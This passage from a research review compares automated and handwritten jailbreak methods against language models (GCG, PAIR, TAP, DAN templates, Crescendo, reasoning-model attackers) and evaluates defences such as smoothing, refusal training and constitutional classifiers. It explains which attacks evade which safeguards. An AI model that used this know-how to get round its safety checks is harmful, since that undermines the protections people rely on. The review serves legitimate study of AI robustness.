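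Chu and colleagues found a much smaller difference between TAP and PAIR than Mehrotra and colleagues did, and on GPT-4 they found a higher success rate for PAIR (80%) than for TAP (71%). Published success rates for GCG on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 differ even more. Chu and colleagues reported 56%, Liu and colleagues 43%, Zhu and colleagues about 10% and Chao and colleagues 2%.

Those four figures differ partly because the tests differed. Many of Chu and colleagues' questions were mild enough for Llama 2 to answer without a jailbreak. Liu and colleagues removed the model's standard system prompt, while Chao and colleagues kept it. Zhu and colleagues rejected empty answers.

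Even within one study, the methods may not be compared on equal terms. Chao and colleagues reported that PAIR jailbroke GPT-4 for 48% of requests, while ten popular handwritten templates averaged 3%. PAIR could use up to 90 prompts per request, but the 3% is the average for a single template, and trying all ten would have given a higher figure. But the researchers had picked the ten templates that worked best, which favours the handwritten prompts. They say that the comparison isn't necessarily fair.

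### Costs, fluency and reuse

Success rates leave out most of the reasons to choose one method over another. In the next table, the run times and the results on other models come from Chu and colleagues. Chao and colleagues measured the queries for GCG and PAIR and the effect of random edits, and Liu and colleagues measured perplexity and how well a prompt worked on other requests. The query figures for GPTFuzz and TAP come from the papers that introduced them. A dash means these studies give no comparable figure.

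| | Handwritten template | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access needed | Chat | Weights | Weights | Chat | Chat | Chat |
| Minutes for 160 questions | About 0 | 2,162 | 699 | 338 | 701 | 772 |
| Queries to the target | One per attempt | 256,000 per request | – | Up to 500 per question | 10–56 per success | About 29 per request |
| Perplexity | 23 | 459–1,532 | 39–54 | – | – | – |
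| Success on Vicuna before and after random edits | – | 56% → 5% | – | – | 88% → 39% | – |
| Success on other requests, Vicuna | 34% | 26% | 74% | – | – | – |
| Average success on seven other models | 51% | 34% | 51% | 36% | 38% | 52% |
| Human work | Writing and updating the text | Choosing the target opening | Supplying a seed prompt | Supplying seed templates | Instructing the attacker | Instructing the attacker |

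GCG is by far the slowest of these methods. Chao and colleagues measured an even wider gap than Chu and colleagues did. In their tests, GCG took 1.8 hours per request on a specialised processor, while PAIR took 34 seconds and cost about three cents. Handwritten templates appear to take almost no time because Chu and colleagues counted only the time it takes to paste in a question. Writing a template takes longer, up to four hours for a persona attack by Shah and colleagues' estimate, but one person can write it once and thousands of others can copy it.

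The random edits come from a defence that makes several altered copies of each prompt, here with 10% of the text changed. GCG's strings depend on exact tokens, so they nearly always stopped working. PAIR's prompts held up better but still lost more than half their successes on Vicuna, and on GPT-3.5 their success rate fell from 51% to 10%. Fluency therefore helps a prompt survive small changes but does not make it robust.

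The row for other requests needs careful reading because Liu and colleagues optimised each GCG suffix and each AutoDAN prompt for one request, then tried it on the next 20. Zou and colleagues optimised their universal version of GCG on many requests at once, so it should do better. PAIR and TAP write a new prompt for every request, so they have less need for one that works on others.

To test transfer, Chu and colleagues took prompts optimised on Vicuna and tried them on seven other models. The handwritten template AIM, which required no search, succeeded on average about as often on those seven models as the best prompts from AutoDAN and TAP. LAA's prompts did better, succeeding 60% of the time. The prompts from GCG, GPTFuzz and PAIR did worse on average than plain questions, which succeeded 39% of the time.

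Chu and colleagues suggest that transfer depends more on a prompt's meaning than on its exact tokens. The good results for AutoDAN and AIM fit this idea, but PAIR's prompts are equally meaningful and transferred only slightly better than GCG's. In Chao and colleagues' own transfer test, from Vicuna to GPT-4, PAIR's prompts succeeded 27% of the time and GCG's 4%. Fluency probably helps, but the choice of requests and target models seems to matter just as much.

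Automation has a clearer advantage when a model changes. Chu and colleagues repeated their tests every two weeks. After OpenAI switched GPT-3.5 to a new version in February 2024, the handwritten templates largely stopped working, while GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP remained fairly stable. Automated attacks can be rerun on the updated model to search for prompts, without anyone having to write a new template.

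### People against programs

A shared template is only one kind of human attack, and probably not the best. A skilled person reads the model's replies and changes approach, much as PAIR's attacker does. Two studies comparing skilled human attackers with automated attacks reached different conclusions.

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) compared expert human red teamers with six automated attacks on models protected by four defences. The red teamers, who could send as many messages as they liked through a chat interface, had a markedly higher success rate. The published dataset of their successful conversations contains 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, an average of about 5.4 prompts each.

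Those extra messages may explain much of the result. Few automated attacks at the time worked over several turns, and developers had mostly tested their defences on single prompts. The study shows that experts who could send several messages beat programs that mostly sent one. It doesn't show how the experts would have done with one message or a program with six.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared automated and manual attempts on a set of red-teaming challenges and found that automation had the higher success rate on most of them, especially where an attacker could explore systematically or look for patterns. People sometimes did better on challenges that called for creative reasoning or an unusual approach. People who can write a program to attack a model may also be more skilled in general, which would make automation look better than it is.

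The two rankings differ partly because the tasks differ. A challenge with a fixed goal gives a program a clear signal of success and rewards repeated attempts, which a program can make without tiring. Getting a defended model to give a complete harmful answer takes more judgement about what to say next. The human participants also differed, since one study hired experts and the other covered a platform's users.

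The field also lacks an agreed measure of success, as *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out. One study can count the requests that an attacker eventually got the model to answer, while another counts successful sessions. A slow, careful expert might score higher on the first measure and a fast program on the second. In discussing how to organise red teaming, the paper concludes that automation should support human judgement instead of replacing it. It does not test whether people or programs break more models.

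Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that both people and automated search could overcome most of the recent defences they tested by adapting the attack to each defence. If so, adapting the attack may matter more than whether a person or a program does it.

### Stronger models as attackers

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models, using attacks in which a model imitates a human red teamer. More capable models were better attackers, but success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. They also fitted a curve that predicts the success rate on a given target from the capability gap between attacker and target.

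Panfilov and colleagues present this as a warning about human red teaming. A person's abilities stay roughly fixed while models improve, so hand-designed attacks will become less effective if people follow the same curve as the attacker models. That is a large assumption, because the curve describes models with a limited number of attempts. People can share their successes, as DAN's users did, so only one of them has to find an attack that works.

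Attack success also correlated with scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. This could mean that knowing how people think helps an attacker persuade a model, which would fit the results on persuasion. But models that do well in one subject tend to do well in others, so the correlation is weak evidence for this.

An attacker model's success depends on more than its general ability. Chao and colleagues tried three attacker models in PAIR, and the largest, GPT-3.5, did worst. With Vicuna as the target, GPT-3.5 succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 78% for Vicuna itself and 88% for Mixtral. They suspect that GPT-3.5 was hindered by its own safety training and by problems formatting its output. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that researchers have used reinforcement learning to train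 attackers with only a billion parameters that can jailbreak much larger models. The capability gap therefore probably matters most when the attacker is a general-purpose model following instructions to attack.

Reasoning models seem to need little more than such instructions. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), Hagendorff and colleagues had four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) try to jailbreak other models in conversation. A later revision of the survey gives the overall success rate as 97.14%. The rate may differ widely between targets, and the chance that any one conversation succeeds may be much lower. Still, the attackers worked over several turns without a person guiding them, which most automated attacks could not do when the expert red teamers beat them in 2024.

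### Does hand design still have an advantage?

People have mostly lost their advantage over models in turning a known idea into prompts. A model can write a persona in seconds, and in the poetry study a model turned 1,200 requests into verse. The handwritten poems succeeded more often than the model's, but they covered different requests, so the higher success rate is weak evidence that people write better prompts.

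People contributed more of the ideas than automated search did. They invented the agreeable opening, the character without rules and the appeal to authority before programs used them. Crescendo also began as a manual attack, and the model that wrote verse had human poems to imitate. Automated search is good at finding working examples of a known type of attack, but a search that starts from DAN will mostly find variants of DAN.

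This appears to be changing. The survey reports that attackers trained by reinforcement learning have come up with readable strategies, such as repetition and getting the model to continue a text. These strategies are fairly simple and resemble tricks people already knew, so they are better evidence that a program can find a strategy without a template than that it can invent a new family of jailbreaks.

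Hand design also remains the easiest method for someone with few resources, because it requires no access to weights, no special hardware and no second model to assist with the attack. Getting a second model to comply can be difficult, as Zeng and colleagues found with GPT-4. Open models that comply are available, but Panfilov and colleagues' results indicate that a weaker attacker model will have difficulty jailbreaking a much stronger target.

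In 2026, people are probably still better at inventing new kinds of jailbreak, while programs are better at exploiting them. The evidence that people are more inventive is mostly historical, and the direct contests between people and programs all date from 2025 or earlier. None gave experts and a modern reasoning model the same requests, number of messages and judge.

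## Defences and their limits against fluent jailbreaks

Many early jailbreak defences were a response to GCG, whose strings look unlike ordinary language, sit in one place at the end of the prompt, and usually stop working if a few characters change. A fluent jailbreak written by a person tends to have none of these weaknesses. Developers have since changed how models learn to refuse, and have added separate classifiers that check users' messages and models' replies.

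### Defences built for strange strings

A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text, exceeds a threshold. The best threshold for catching GCG strings is near 1,000. The handwritten DAN prompt that Liu and colleagues measured had a perplexity of 23, so a filter strict enough to catch it would also block a lot of ordinary writing.

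Erase-and-Check deletes tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the attacker appends no more tokens than the method deletes, one of the shortened versions is the bare request, so the method provably catches the attack at least as often as the filter catches bare requests. This works when someone adds odd tokens to a plain question about how a novel ends. If the question is part of a scene between two librarians, deleting the last lines shortens the scene but doesn't isolate the question.

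SmoothLLM makes *N* copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and goes with the majority of the model's replies. If α is the chance that the changes break the attack in one copy, the chance that they break it in at least half the copies is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. If each of ten copies independently has an 80% chance of defeating the jailbreak, the chance that at least half of them do is over 99%. If each has only a 10% chance, it is about 0.2%. Voting therefore helps only if the edits usually work on a single copy. They usually do when the jailbreak is a string that depends on exact tokens, but not when it is a story, because spelling mistakes leave the story's meaning intact.

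Two related methods make larger changes. Semantic Smoothing paraphrases or summarises the prompt, and Self-Denoised Smoothing hides some of the tokens and has the model fill the gaps. Both try to preserve the prompt's meaning so that harmless requests still work, but a fluent jailbreak also depends on its meaning.

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested these five defences and a conversation monitor on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They used their set of 100 public jailbreaks and collected 13,800 records, including repeated runs at different settings. The table gives attack success rates for jailbreaks sent as a single message.

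| Defence | What it assumes about the attack | Phi-4 (%) | Granite 4.1 (%) | Average of six models (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 24 | 56 | 13.3 |
| Perplexity filter | The text is unusual | 11 | 52 | 11.5 |
| Erase-and-Check | It sits at the end of the prompt | 20 | 43 | 13.2 |
| SmoothLLM | Small edits break it | 38 | 49 | 15.2 |
| Semantic Smoothing | Paraphrasing breaks it | 32 | 62.5 | 16.0 |
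| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Refilling hidden words breaks it | 36 | 28 | 10.7 |

The other four models refused all 100 prompts even without a defence, so these results depend almost entirely on Phi-4 and Granite. On this test, choosing a better-trained model did far more to prevent jailbreaks than adding a defence to a weak one.

Before looking at the data, Pratap and colleagues predicted how each defence would behave if its assumption failed, which makes the clearest results more convincing. The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records at any of five thresholds. Erase-and-Check gave the same success rate whether it removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

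They also conclude that defences can make models less safe, because 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence had a higher success rate than the undefended model. This conclusion is less certain, because five of the 11 involve Erase-and-Check or the perplexity filter, which only block prompts and so can't make a model more willing to answer. Yet the success rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11% with Erase-and-Check. Changes of that size probably come from variation between runs or from mistakes by the judge, a small safety classifier. The 14-point rise on Phi-4 with SmoothLLM is not much bigger.

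Self-Denoised Smoothing halved Granite's rate, an improvement too large to dismiss as chance. The defence may have worked because hiding 30% of a prompt sometimes removes part of the role-play. But Phi-4's rate rose with the same defence, so anyone relying on it would need to test it on their own model first.

The conversation monitor missed most of the successful attacks that spread a request over several messages. Resistance to single-message jailbreaks also poorly predicted resistance to these longer attacks. DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo 3.1 both refused every single-message jailbreak, but the longer attacks succeeded 76% of the time on DeepSeek-R1 and 5% of the time on OLMo 3.1.

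The audit is a preprint about models running on a local machine, and it left out output classifiers and changes to training. Its prompts came from public collections and were not tailored to the defences. An attacker who adapted to a defence would presumably do better, so the table more likely overestimates the already weak protection than underestimates it.

### Refusing in the middle of an answer

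Changing the model's training can address the causes of jailbreaks more directly. One cause is that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of a reply. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces decoupled refusal training (DeRTa), which tries to fix this by teaching a model to refuse at any point in an answer.

Each training example has a harmful request *q*, a refusal *r* and a harmful answer *r̂*. The method minimises

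$$-\log P(r\mid q,\hat r_{<k})\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat r|}\log P(\text{sorry}\mid q,\hat r_{<t})$$

averaged over the examples. In the first part, the model sees the beginning of the harmful answer, cut off at a random point *k*, and learns to continue with the refusal. In the second, it learns at every position in the harmful answer that the next word should be "sorry". If the harmful answer gives away the end of a novel, the model practises stopping after every word of the spoiler, not just once.

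Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3 70B on 60,000 ordinary examples and 3,000 harmful requests, then judged its answers by hand. The table gives attack success rates for handwritten DAN-style jailbreaks, for PAIR, and for a white-box attack that makes the model continue a text instead of answering a user.

| Safety training | Handwritten (%) | PAIR (%) | Forced continuation (%) |
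| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary refusals | 44.0 | 80 | 90.5 |
| Adding harmful beginnings | 35.5 | 78 | 25.0 |
| Adding "sorry" at every position | 6.5 | 36 | 5.0 |
| Adding both | 1.5 | 24 | 4.0 |

The second row resembles the fix that Qi and colleagues tried on Llama 2. That fix helped a great deal when the attacker forced the model to continue an answer, but it did little against prompts that only persuade the model to begin one. Training the model to switch to a refusal at every position accounted for most of the improvement against handwritten jailbreaks.

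Late refusals account for only part of that gain. A model given ordinary safety training on twice as many examples failed on 82 of the 200 questions in the handwritten test. The DeRTa model handled 79 of those safely. In 41 cases it started a harmful answer and then stopped, and in the other 38 it never started one. Training on harmful answers may therefore also have made the model better at recognising harmful requests, as Yuan and colleagues intended.

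Meta's chat version of Llama 3 70B, which had much more extensive training, was already down to 3% on the handwritten jailbreaks and 36% on PAIR. Adding DeRTa lowered these to 0% and 2%. Scores for mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions hardly changed for the pretrained model and fell slightly for the chat version. But those tests are a poor check for the mistake one would most expect from this training, which is apologising halfway through a crime story.

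### Separating refusal from unlearning

A second problem is that direct preference optimisation (DPO) rewards a model for raising the ratio of refusals to harmful answers, even if it refuses less often. Suppose a model refuses 50% of the time and gives a particular harmful answer 10% of the time, a ratio of 5 to 1. If training cuts refusals to 40% and the harmful answer to 0.1%, the ratio rises to 400 to 1. Nearly 60% of the model's replies are now something else, which might be harmful in a way the training never covered.

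Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, show that DPO's training signal also fades once the gap is wide. Their alternative, DOOR, has two parts. One directly raises the probability of a refusal, including after the first words of a harmful answer. The other, which they call unlearning, lowers the probability of the harmful answer. A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the words that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot".

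They compared these methods with circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024. This training pushes the activations that accompany harmful answers away from their usual direction, so the model can't coherently continue those answers. Capping persona drift and subtracting a jailbreak vector also act on activations, but they must be applied each time the model runs.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. The multi-turn attacks follow Crescendo. The last column is the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of requests that test for excessive caution.

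| Training | Forced openings (%) | Multi-turn (%) | AutoDAN (%) | XSTest refusals (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original chat model | 54.7 | 52.1 | 19.8 | 40.9 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 52.1 | 13.8 | 45.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 48.9 | 9.5 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 44.7 | 8.8 | 44.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 33.8 | 21.3 | 0.0 | 40.4 |

DOOR was designed to stop models from continuing a harmful opening, and it nearly eliminated that problem, but gradual escalation still worked almost as often as before. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the training data lacked long conversations. If so, it is a case of mismatched generalisation, which deeper refusals don't fix. W-DOOR did better on the small Gemma 2 2B, where the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 55.4% to 34.7%.

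Circuit breakers had the opposite pattern, with the best results on multi-turn attacks and AutoDAN and much weaker results on forced openings. They react to the content of the answer, so how the conversation reached it may matter less. But the circuit-breaker model was ready-made and trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

### Reasoning about a written policy

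Another approach is to teach the model the rules themselves as well as examples of refusals. OpenAI introduced this method, called deliberative alignment, for its o-series reasoning models in 2024. OpenAI first trains the model on worked examples whose reasoning refers to the relevant part of a written safety policy, then uses reinforcement learning with a grader that can see the policy. The trained model reasons about which rules apply to a request before answering it.

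Having a model work out what a prompt asks for before it replies mainly addresses mismatched generalisation. A model trained to refuse only plainly worded requests may not refuse a harmful request written as a poem, but it can apply the same rule once it has identified the request. This step also moves the decision whether to refuse away from the first words of the reply.

Models that reason before answering have had mixed results against hand-designed attacks. The GPT-5 models resisted nearly all of the handwritten poems, but OpenAI's two open-weight models gave unsafe answers to at least half of them. When past-tense questions succeeded against the o1 models, the model had often identified the possible harm, so the failure was in how it applied the rules.

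### Classifiers around the model

A separate classifier has only one task, so a prompt can't exploit competing objectives as it can in a chat model. However, the classifier can still label its input incorrectly.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's classifiers, which guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list, written in ordinary language, of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The permitted list matters as much as the restricted one, because the classifier learns from it to allow harmless content such as explanations of high-school chemistry.

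A model without refusal training uses the constitution to write requests and both harmful and harmless answers to them. Anthropic then translates and paraphrases this material, wraps it in known jailbreaks, and has a model invent new attacks, some of them spread over several turns. Anthropic also adds ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms. The variety is meant to counter mismatched generalisation, and detection improved with more data, more kinds of rewording and larger classifiers.

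One classifier checks the prompt. Another estimates, after each token of the reply, how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and stops the reply if the estimate gets too high.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Their methods included DAN prompts, role-play, gradual escalation and splitting a task into harmless parts. None of the 113 reports they submitted got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine got more than six answered at that level, though Sharma and colleagues think the best reports mostly exploited the grading.

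On a sample of the participants' prompts, the success rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training and 14% for one with ordinary refusal training. An input classifier reduced it to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%, so nearly all of the reduction came from the classifiers.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. Anthropic then built an improved version that covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. No human red teamers attacked that version in the study.

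A public test followed in February 2025. An unofficial learning site's page on *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that four of 339 active participants passed all eight levels, one of them with what Anthropic considered a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also reports that its bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

The programmer Simon Willison criticised the emphasis on universal jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that answers only some of the questions would still show a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues reason that a non-expert needs reliable help with every step of a long process. If each of ten steps independently had a 60% chance of a good answer, all ten would succeed only 0.6% of the time. But an attacker can retry the steps that fail, and someone with training may need help with only one. The argument is therefore weaker for people who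 already know most of the process than for beginners.

### The second generation

Attacks found in further testing got past Anthropic's first classifier design, partly because it checked prompts and replies separately. However, two of these attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt.

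This took more computation, so they then tried two stages, in which a classifier that needs little computation screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe that uses the guarded model's activations. By the paper's estimate for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, a probe takes about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion. The probe also makes different mistakes from a separate classifier, so the two work better together than either alone.

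Probes rely on the model's internal representations, which often still mark a jailbroken request as harmful. They may also be a low-compute way to reach the safety-capability parity that Wei and colleagues proposed, because a probe can use any information the guarded model has extracted from the request.

Red teamers tried to get each system to answer eight questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

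| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Cost compared with the first system | Production traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The drop in compute is the most certain of these results. If the first system in the table used about as much compute as the 2025 version, the final one adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

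The evidence for better robustness is weaker. The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, and about 1,736 hours of red teaming produced no universal jailbreak. But if the first and final systems were equally robust, the 14 vulnerabilities would split at least this favourably for the final system by chance about 15% of the time. The questions, rewards and guarded models also changed between some of the tests.

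A bounty programme can miss jailbreaks that the best attackers would find. Participants in one programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### The price in harmless requests

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But they measured the older design at 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement may come from differences in how the systems were set up and measured. The 2025 figure is also imprecise because it rests on about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. With the broader constitution, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

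Even a low refusal rate can mean that most refusals are mistakes, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose ten requests in a million are dangerous and a classifier catches nine of them. If it refuses 0.05% of all requests, it refuses 500 of the million, and 491 of those are harmless.

False alarms are also spread unevenly across subjects. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more on chemistry questions than on overall traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless science requests than the separate classifiers did. A low average rate can therefore hide a high rate in one subject. If chemistry made up 1% of traffic and attracted every false alarm, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that one in 20 chemistry questions was refused.

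Refusal training seems to cause more mistaken refusals than the classifiers do, but the two were tested on different kinds of requests. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo to resist past-tense requests completely made it refuse at least 22% of harmless requests, which were chosen to be close to the harmful ones. Almost everything on Claude.ai is far from weapons of mass destruction, so the classifiers' low refusal rates don't show that they could block every restricted behaviour with as few mistaken refusals.

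More robustness doesn't always mean more mistaken refusals. As Zhao and colleagues continued training with W-DOOR, forced openings succeeded less often and the refusal rate on XSTest also fell, which suggests that the model was getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The XSTest figures may include some correct refusals, though. A rate of 40.9% is very high for an ordinary chat model on harmless requests, and XSTest also contains 200 unsafe prompts.

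### Where frontier systems stand

The most recent evidence on commercial models comes largely from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests them before and after release. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over several turns.

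OpenAI tested the next version, GPT-5.6, more heavily. According to its system card, the company used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Human experts and outside testers also searched for them.

AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to the account of the system card in *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security vendor Penligent. The article also reports that the jailbroken model seemed to keep its performance on public hacking benchmarks, so these attacks apparently caused little of the quality loss seen with many older jailbreaks. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and mitigated them before release.

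Fixing those attacks is useful, but the testers succeeded in every round, which suggests that other attacks remained. They were specialists, and an ordinary user might need far longer to do what took them a few hours.

The Anthropic tests covered weapons of mass destruction, while the AISI results cover hacking, where a classifier can't be as strict without blocking much of the work that defenders do. The fact that Anthropic's bounty participants found so little therefore doesn't show that its defences are stronger than OpenAI's.

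For this reason, OpenAI relies on several layers of protection. Its system card says that the safeguards should prevent severe harm even if an attacker completes one step, and that the company can reserve the most sensitive cyber and biological capabilities for trusted defenders.
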